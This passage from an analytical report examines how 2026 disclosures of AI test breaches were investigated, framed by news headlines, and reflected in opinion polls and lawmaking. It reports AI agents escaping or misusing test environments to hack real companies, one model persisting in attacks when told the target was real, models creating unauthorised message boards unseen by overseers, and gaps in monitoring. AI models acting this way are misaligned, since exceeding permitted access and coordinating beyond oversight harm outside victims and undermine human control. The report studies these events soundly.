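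Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and a roadmap would add to the risk METR was describing. But readers cannot tell whether a given deletion protected the public or the company, which was about to sell shares.

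METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Publishing the missing evidence might not have resolved much, though, because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The redaction statement at least shows that the published argument is incomplete. Without that statement, readers might have mistaken the published index for METR's main evidence.

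### What employees can add

Reviewers get some of their best information from staff. METR spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, and several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One suggested that the models did this because they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Both points lay outside METR's terms, so it could report them but not investigate them.

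Employees may also know whether monitoring was connected during a test. OpenAI has admitted that its monitor for written reasoning did not cover the July hacking tests, but the terms METR worked under kept it from assessing the safeguards. A later exercise came closer to such an assessment. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

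Staff opinions still need checking. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 brought more general criticism. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger thus accepted much of Coxon's warning about extinction without accepting his criticism of Anthropic.

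David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because he knew how OpenAI prepared the documents that outsiders depend on. But his claim about the culture is hard to test, and so is OpenAI's general assurance. A resignation adds most to the record when it comes with a date, document or decision that others can check.

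The possibility of a leak can affect a lab's choices even if nobody talks. Suppose 73 people know about an incident and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁷³, or about 52 per cent, the point at which disclosure became the lab's better choice in the earlier example. If the public rewards candour, disclosure becomes the better choice with only 44 people. Real employees do not act independently, since one leak may encourage another and shared loyalty may keep everyone quiet. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes each employee more likely to reveal an incident.

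The risk of a leak gives a lab more reason to announce a striking event that half the company has heard about than to publish a detail from logs that five people have read. A lab can also make a leak less likely by telling fewer people, but this secrecy would reduce safety somewhat by making it more likely that a warning, like the one about OpenAI's message board, never reaches the people in charge.

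Reviewers who work inside a lab and can publish what they find put pressure on it to disclose incidents quickly if it wants to announce them first. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings on risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

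## How the press turns a disclosure into a story

Few people will read METR's 91-page report or a lab's own post. Most learn of a breach from a news story, whose writer has chosen a few facts and put one of them in the headline.

### What a frame is

In Entman's (1993) widely used definition, from *Framing*, a writer *frames* an event by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what should happen next (though a frame need not have all four parts). For example, much American foreign news during the cold war treated a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned them and recommended supporting the other side.

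Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it when the researchers described it as 400 certain deaths.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman also distinguishes a story that mentions a few contrary facts from one that offers a rival explanation. A reporter can get every fact right and still leave most readers with the view presented in the headline. But readers also interpret a story through their own beliefs, so finding a frame in a text does not prove that it changed anyone's mind.

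### Four frames for the same breaches

In coverage of July and August 2026, some writers described a *machine out of control*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that models were "getting scary good at breaking rules". The obvious remedy is a way to stop the machine, and the Office of Rep. Lieu proposed one in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). But the same frame can lead to other remedies. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) expected American regulation to fail and wanted the government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills, so that defenders could use them.

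Others described a *laboratory accident*, in which people had failed to seal a test. In this account, the remedy is better engineering, such as "air-gapped" computers with no outside connection. The title of the Washington Post's July 24 article, *For years, they worried AI might break free* (De Vynck, Tiku and Duncan, 2026), suggests a machine out of control, but the article quotes a security executive, Joshua Saxe, who rejected that reading. He compared it to lighting a cigarette beside jet fuel and then blaming the fuel for the explosion.

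The *negligent company* frame presents the accident as something the company should have known how to avoid. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article, contrasts the safety promises that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made to senators in 2023 with their staff's failure to notice the break-outs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Post that the companies were moving too fast to do things well. Blaming carelessness implies that the remedy is outside pressure, and the article quotes a congressman who wanted both chief executives to testify.

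Finally, some critics saw the disclosure as a *publicity stunt*, which implies that readers should discount the company's claims. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also accuses the company of recklessly running models with fewer guardrails in a badly sealed environment that nobody watched closely. A reader who reads only the first complaint might dismiss a real break-in because the company's account of it was self-serving.

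Many stories mix these frames, and an editor can change the emphasis without changing the reporting. The Inquirer's headline begins with the companies' broken promise. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, ran the same Washington Post article under the headline *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), which begins with the AI models.

The evidence supports parts of both the negligence and the out-of-control frames. Investigators later established that nobody was properly monitoring the tests, and that Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays where it was told the victim was real. A story that blames only the company or only the model leaves out one of these findings.

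### Ten headlines beside the labs' posts

OpenAI titled its July 21 post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Anthropic titled its post "Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations". Both titles mention testing but not hacking.

OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its post, but Fatimah wrote for DW that OpenAI "says" its model went rogue, and the Associated Press later did much the same. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that this framing let the company blame the model. He had a point about the effect, but the press introduced the word "rogue", although OpenAI's own term, "hyperfocused", also pushed readers toward blaming the model.

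Straight Arrow also reports that national media mostly adopted the framing of OpenAI's post, which is only partly right. ABC7's headline repeated the company's word "unprecedented" but added that the technology acted "on its own", which OpenAI had not written. KSJD's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026) also overstates the models' independence. The models chose Hugging Face as a target without being told to, but the test had instructed them to hack.

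A headline that stays close to a company's wording is not necessarily neutral. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) followed OpenAI in presenting the two companies as partners investigating together. Someone who read only that headline would not learn that one company's models had attacked the other.

Anthropic's disclosure allows a stricter comparison because the company specifically denied that Claude had deliberately tried to escape. A misunderstanding had left the internet connection open. PBS and Fortune ran the same Associated Press article about the disclosure, which never describes an escape by Claude. PBS used the headline *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), while Fortune used *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

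Muncaster (2026) made the same claim for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*. The verbs "discloses" and "reveals" make both headlines appear to report an admission by Anthropic. Muncaster's article does explain the open connection, but it describes the models as breaking free in the same sentence. Specialists were no more careful, judging by the title of the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

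"Escaped" is accurate for OpenAI's models, which exploited a flaw to get out. It is imprecise at best for Claude, whose internet connection was left open. The difference affects the remedy, since an escape calls for stronger barriers and an open connection calls for someone to check the existing ones. Several outlets conveyed this. Defense One (2026) said directly below its headline that the models "were inadvertently given access to the internet". CyberScoop named the outside testing partner, Irregular, near the top. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* reported Anthropic's denial near the end, but made it stronger by omitting the word "deliberately".

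None of the ten headlines in the table below mentions that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Tarre mentioned this in the second paragraph, and De Vynck and colleagues much further down, after lawmakers' reactions. Four articles on Anthropic's disclosure left it out: those by the Associated Press, Muncaster and Help Net Security, and *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026), for Android Authority. This may be partly because of where the labs put the information in their own posts. OpenAI mentioned "reduced cyber refusals" in its opening paragraph, while Anthropic mentioned the missing safeguards in the middle of a paragraph listing its models.

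Fox Business used the mildest verb, "accessed", in its headline *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Five of the six headlines about Anthropic mention testing, compared with none of the four about OpenAI. Ten headlines are too few to show that the press treated the two companies differently.

| Report | What the headline has the models doing | Mentions testing | Main change from the lab's post |
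|---|---|---|---|
| **On OpenAI's disclosure** | | | |
| Fatimah, DW | "went rogue and hacked" | No | Attributes "rogue" to OpenAI |
| Axios | Causing a breach | No | One model instead of several |
| KSJD | "hacked" a company "by themselves" | No | Drops the instruction to hack |
| Tarre, SecurityBrief | Nothing | No | Drops the models' part in the attack |
| **On Anthropic's disclosure** | | | |
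| Chan, PBS | "hacked" | Yes | Plainer word for unauthorised access |
| Chan, Fortune | "broke out of its cage and hacked" | No | Adds an escape |
| Muncaster, Infosecurity Magazine | "Escaped", "Breaching" | Yes | Adds an escape |
| Sinkewicz, Fox Business | "accessed" | Yes | Drops the lack of authorisation |
| Help Net Security | "breached" | Yes | Very little |
| Horne, Android Authority | "hacking" | Yes | Stresses the failed seal |

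### What larger studies of AI news found

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is a much larger study of AI coverage, though its articles predate the breaches. It analysed 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the other 4,000 were included for comparison. Two language models extracted the moral of each story and rated its tone.

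North American stories about AI stressed risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation more than stories elsewhere did. They had a 33.1 per cent predicted probability of being negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. But the figure for North American articles on other subjects was higher still, at 40.8 per cent. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for tone. Much of the alarm in North American coverage of AI therefore seems to reflect how the region's newspapers cover everything. One weakness of the method is that the two language models' rankings of moral keywords agreed only moderately.

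The share of news articles on each type of AI risk also varies by country, except for privacy and security, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that found a recurring story in which change is unavoidable, its outcome is uncertain, and governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power. The researchers warn against dismissing such coverage as hype.

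The press describes AI as human-like less often than critics of such language suggest. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, published between 2022 and 2024. Of the articles mainly about language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent that does things, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly gave it a human-like mind, and none gave it feelings. The framing varied by outlet rather than by region. Explicit denials of such qualities were also rare, appearing in about 6 per cent of the sentences that had a language model as their subject. The articles predate incidents in which AI agents broke into companies, which are hard to describe without verbs of action.

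### Whether human-like verbs change readers' minds

Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that words such as "rogue" and "escape" suit AI companies, because the public will hold people less responsible when a machine seems to act on its own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the problem of control harder. The worry predates the breaches, and Tech Policy Press describes how major outlets reported that the chatbot Grok had apologised when a user had prompted it to write the apology. Brookings warns that similar wording has reached legislation, which describes tools that "make" decisions.

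Seth also said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is an overstatement, because Claude's testers had told it to capture a flag but had not told it to upload malware to a public registry.

Experiments only partly support the critics. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous medical advice had put people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the program had "generated" a recommendation. Average blame for the AI was almost the same, at 49.9 and 49.1 on a scale of 1 to 100.

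In a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, students with little experience did blame the AI more when the wording made it the grammatical agent. In the same model, this wording reduced blame for the company, especially among experienced students, although the raw average for company blame was slightly higher with it (72.1 against 69.3). Because the results depend so heavily on the analysis, the study needs repeating with more people.

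*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the main packets used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and the other half put the same content in mechanical terms. The combined results favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including blame and loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other.

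Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views of who is responsible for harm barely changed. The content of a text therefore seems to affect readers' views more than its verbs do, at least after one sitting.

This evidence may not apply to news of a breach. The packets were neutral explainers. When Hou and colleagues looked at language models alone, the results on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive. The researchers also could not test the effect of reading "rogue" every day for a month. None of these experiments compared "tried to escape" with "used an open connection" in a report of a real incident.

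How researchers ask about blame can matter as much as how a story describes the AI. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises research by Joo, who found that people blame an AI more when it seems human. Participants then blamed the company less, but only if they had to divide the blame among the parties rather than rate each one separately. A headline with room for one culprit may work like asking readers to divide the blame, but a longer article can hold both the model and its maker responsible.

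### What reporters added, and what happened to corrections

Journalists added facts that were missing from the labs' posts. OpenAI did not name the four outside services whose accounts its agents had entered. On July 28, Reuters reported that the agents had also got into systems at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and Forlini confirmed this for Fortune. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had recognised its own part only after Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI's staff said the same on stage about a week after the Reuters report.

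Hugging Face then quietly corrected its account of the Modal story to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the agents had used an unprotected program belonging to one of Modal's customers. Forlini reported the change the same day. The correction seems to have spread, since the August 6 article from the Office of Rep. Lieu referred accurately to a customer of another AI company.

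Reporters can also connect incidents that companies disclose separately. The Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta had a breach much like one of Anthropic's. A Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one with the same name. Meta blamed Irregular, the contractor Anthropic had also used, for wrongly allowing internet access. Together, the incidents point to a shared weakness in how labs buy tests, which readers of only one company's post would have missed.

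OpenAI's later revelations got prominent coverage when they were dramatic. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* called the July post "accurate as far as it goes" and the fuller story, told in a talk at the Black Hat conference, much more alarming. The Post's long article of August 10 was largely about that talk. It opened with staff failing to notice the misbehaviour for weeks, but the technical report of August 26 showed that one team had noticed forbidden internet access in May, which is arguably worse for OpenAI.

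The large studies of AI news stop in 2024, so we don't know whether that report reached as many people as the first headlines. At least some readers got a more colourful version. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) describes a widely discussed essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who set out to demystify the August reports and called the agents "civilizations". Neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers had used that word, but OpenAI had used similar language when it wrote of an agent "ecosystem" and quoted the agents calling themselves a "swarm".

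## What incidents do to public trust

Most Americans were wary of AI companies before any lab announced a test breach. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) prints the answers without labels, but it appears that 12 per cent trusted the companies and 70 per cent did not. A similar figure from autumn 2026 would therefore not show that the breaches had damaged trust, which would require answers to the same question from before and after July 2026.

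### Opinion before the July disclosures

American opinion of AI began to worsen in about April 2025. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 18, 2025 (give or take a few weeks), then fell by about 0.98 points a year. In the last 30 days of data, it was still slightly positive, at 0.46.

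At that rate, support would have dropped by another third of a point between the end of May and the end of September 2026 even without the breaches. To blame the breaches for a decline, one would have to show that support fell faster than this. Jones extended the trend to predict an average of 0.01 in December 2026. The survey is still running and its data are public, so anyone can check that forecast. A result far below it would suggest that something had sped up the decline.

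Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a similar change. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. In both years, only 5 per cent thought that the people leading AI development represented their interests.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 taking part both times. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, which makes it a useful baseline. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 48.9 to 60.6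 per cent, so people can turn sharply against one part of the industry while their general view of AI stays the same.

Some polls published in August 2026 do not reflect the breaches, despite their timing. Pew Research Center reported on August 18 that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but it had interviewed its 3,488 respondents in June. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) compares that figure with 37 per cent in 2021 and calls scepticism "skyrocketing". However, IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal* notes that Pew's figure had already reached 52 per cent in 2023, so opinion on this question was no worse in June 2026 than in 2023.

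### Polls taken during and after the disclosures

Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, and 53 per cent expected more harm than good, two points lower than in March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The March poll had a sample of 1,397 and a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September sample was about as large, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. This is good evidence against a large jump in pessimism. However, the question is about daily life rather than trust in AI labs, and someone might think OpenAI reckless but still find ChatGPT useful.

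In the same September poll, 24 per cent of people had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had not so much or none. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure. Even after a summer of stories about rogue agents, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 per cent).

The news broke during a survey of 5,154 adults led by Rutgers University, which ran from July 5 to August 1. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46 per cent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, barely changed since late 2024. But confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19 to 30 per cent.

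Rutgers reports only combined figures for the four weeks. If interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before July 21 and 2,200 on or after that date. Comparing the two groups could reveal a shift in confidence of about three or four points, although the volunteers who answered later might have differed in other ways.

In CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to a Bulgarian article, *Според повечето американци изкуственият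 интелект се развива твърде бързо*. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The summer's break-ins may have contributed to the fear of hacking, but 69 per cent of respondents in Annenberg's survey, which ended before OpenAI's disclosure, already expected AI to be bad for privacy and data security.

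Differences in wording can look like changes in opinion. In a September poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, 39 per cent of people said AI was having a negative effect on society. A few weeks later, 57 per cent in the ABC poll called it bad for society. Opinion almost certainly did not move 18 points in that time. About half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or did not answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose "good" or "bad". In a survey described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52 per cent chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

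Questions about trust can also leave unclear whether they are about honesty or competence. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans on November 13 to rate how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies were "in general", which left respondents to decide which quality they were judging. A frank admission of failure could make leaders seem more honest but less competent.

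The table shows questions that pollsters asked more than once. Only Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos asked their questions both in the months before the disclosures and well after them. Of the two, only Quinnipiac's row has exact earlier figures.

| Poll | What it measured | Before July 21, 2026 | During or after the disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
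| Rutgers | Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (July 5 to August 1) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | Asked from March, never above 39% | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% (February–March), 39.5% (June–July) | None |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% (2023), 52% (June 2026) | None |

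### Whether three points is a change

In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September. That was the highest share since the series began in March, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll questioned 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points.

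That margin applies to one poll. A comparison of two polls has a larger margin, because chance affects both. If the August sample was the same size, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.75 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of just under 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. If opinion had not changed at all, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 per cent of the time.

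The margin is probably wider in practice, because pollsters give some answers more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, and this makes the results less precise. In Annenberg's survey, weighting had the same effect as dividing the sample size by 1.67. The same correction here would raise the margin to almost 5 points. To be reasonably confident that a 3-point rise was real, a pollster would need about 2,000 people in each poll, or 3,300 with this much weighting.

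"The highest since March" is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question monthly, September's poll was the seventh, and the latest of seven polls would be the highest one time in seven even if opinion had not changed.

The comparison also starts too late to measure the effect of the first disclosures, because OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their breaches in July, before the August poll. A real rise between August and September would have to come from something later, such as OpenAI's technical report of August 26 or events unrelated to the breaches. The September poll closed four days before the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach, so it can't show the effect of that announcement.

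The poll is stronger evidence of how worried people were than of whether worry was rising or falling. In September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, against 13 per cent who thought it would be bad. Reuters/Ipsos had also reported 73 per cent in June, but that was the share worried about the increased use of AI, so the matching figures do not show that concern about the companies had stayed the same.

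### Other causes in the same months

Even a clear rise in distrust would be hard to attribute to the breaches, because there was other prominent AI news at the time. In September, Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger warned about extinction. AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of the September sample said they had followed news of those calls. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax".

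People worried about jobs throughout the year. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports a June poll of 4,531 adults in which 53 per cent feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. Data centres became an issue in the November elections, and Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) had already described them as an emerging political issue in a mid-June poll.

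Party loyalty was also changing opinion. In the reputation survey behind Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. If Republicans were warming to AI for other reasons, a breach that lowered trust equally in both parties might not show up in a national average.

These causes are also hard to separate from the breaches. People may have taken Coxon's criticism of the labs more seriously because of the summer's news, so an analysis that removed the effect of the resignation might also remove part of the effect of the breaches.

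### What experiments add

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who learns about an event. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) did this with news of political campaigns using AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. In June 2024 they divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of about 500. One group read about deceptive uses of AI, such as fake videos and impersonation. Another read about its use in routine office work, a third read about its use in contacting voters, and the fourth read nothing.

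Participants then said whether the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Among those who had read about deception, 38 per cent agreed, compared with 29 per cent of those who had read nothing. The margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 6 points, so the effect could be small or large, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who had read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives.

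The deception did little damage to the campaigners' reputations. In a second experiment, with 4,451 people, the researchers attributed it to either Democratic or Republican candidates. Neither party's supporters thought less of their own side, and independents did not think less of either party. Democrats did become more supportive of halting AI, whichever party had done the deceiving.

If people reacted to AI breaches in the same way, OpenAI's break-in would increase support for restricting AI more than it would reduce trust in OpenAI. But the campaigns misused a tool that obeyed them, whereas OpenAI's models attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. Voters could also condemn the technology without condemning the party, because a party has loyal supporters and did not build the AI it used. That is harder with a lab, which makes the technology. The participants also read only one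 short text, while the public read about the breaches for months.

Hou and colleagues tested articles about catastrophe, which are closer in subject and lowered confidence in safety testing, but these were warnings rather than reports of something a lab had done. Research on companies and politicians that are the first to report their own bad news is closer to a lab's decision to disclose a breach, but it did not involve AI. None of these experiments gave people a lab's account of a breach and then measured their trust in that lab.

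Lower trust in labs would probably strengthen support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found in a 2023 survey that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted government more favoured them. This is a correlation, so a dislike of regulation might lead people to trust companies rather than the reverse. The breach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, could weaken trust in government and so might also reduce support for regulation.

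Support for rules was already high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, reports that mandatory safety standards were more popular than every alternative it offered. In Annenberg's survey, the share who thought the government had done too little was 65 per cent in the spring and 68 per cent in the summer. With so many people in favour, a breach may do more to make existing supporters care about the issue than to create new ones, but few of these polls measure how much people care.

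### Whether one lab's breach hurts the others

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the public's hostility has little to do with any one company's conduct. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades, with AI only the latest example. If he is right, one more incident has little effect on trust. The explanation is also convenient for him, since Anthropic has just disclosed several incidents.

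Many people seem to judge AI companies as a group. The consultancy Veleonis surveyed 1,566 registered voters in May, before the disclosures, for *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent named no company or were unsure. In Britain, 59 per cent of respondents viewed AI companies unfavourably, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Only daily users of AI were more favourable than unfavourable, and 76 per cent of people who never used it were unfavourable.

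Some people cannot blame the right lab because they have not heard of it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 per cent of 1,690 adults recognised ChatGPT but 51 per cent recognised Claude. Someone who has never heard of Claude or Anthropic and reads that Claude broke into three companies can only blame AI in general. OpenAI may take some of the blame for its rivals' breaches because its product is the best known.

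People can distinguish between AI companies when someone tells them what each has done. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3, 2026. One question described an incident involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Slingshot's *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that outrage was the most common reaction (34 per cent) and that many people blamed Musk personally. Another question described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and supporters of both parties praised the company. However, Slingshot supplied the company's name and the story each time, and these questions did not test whether the Grok incident lowered trust in other companies.

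Companies with other popular products may lose less trust after an AI incident. Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Google is also a leading AI developer, but most people know it through its search engine. A breach at OpenAI might therefore reduce trust in Anthropic more than in Google, though no one in these surveys rated the companies both before and after a breach.

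An accident can spread distrust of a whole technology, even to other countries. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the German government shut down all of Germany's nuclear plants, according to IPS Journal. But Fukushima is a poor guide to the effects of AI test breaches, which have physically hurt nobody and led to no evacuations.

### Whether the public rewards candour

Ratings of the labs' leaders give no clear sign that openness increases public trust. In the May survey of registered voters, more people viewed Amodei unfavourably than favourably, by 33 points. For Sam Altman of OpenAI, the gap was 51 points. But Amodei did worse than Altman in a CNBC survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August. About 75 per cent did not trust Amodei to handle AI responsibly, compared with about 70 per cent for Altman, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首*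 (2026).

The two surveys do not show that Amodei lost ground because Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, since they asked different questions of different age groups. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, did about as badly as Amodei in the August survey, although his company had announced no comparable breach. Amodei's better rating in May does not prove that candour was rewarded either, since Anthropic's recent public dispute with the military may have affected it.

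People can reward candour only if they know who was candid, and many may remember only that an AI hacked somebody.

The yearly survey reported by Axios will measure company reputations again in May 2027 if it stays on schedule, but a year of other news will have come between it and the last one. An experiment could give a clearer answer sooner. Researchers could tell one group that a lab had disclosed its own breach, tell another that a victim had exposed the same breach, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three how much they trust that lab and a rival. If about a quarter of people trust the leaders of AI companies, as in Quinnipiac's September poll, each group would need roughly 1,200 people for a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

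## How lawmakers use disclosed incidents

Public opinion of AI barely moved after the summer's disclosures, but two days after OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, two members of the US House were citing the breach as a reason to let the government shut AI systems down. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how an event can lead to a law, and each implies something different about what this breach could have changed.

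### Two theories of policy change

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore have little chance to prepare their story. Groups that already wanted change can use the event to argue that current policy has failed, while their opponents try to make it look small or exceptional.

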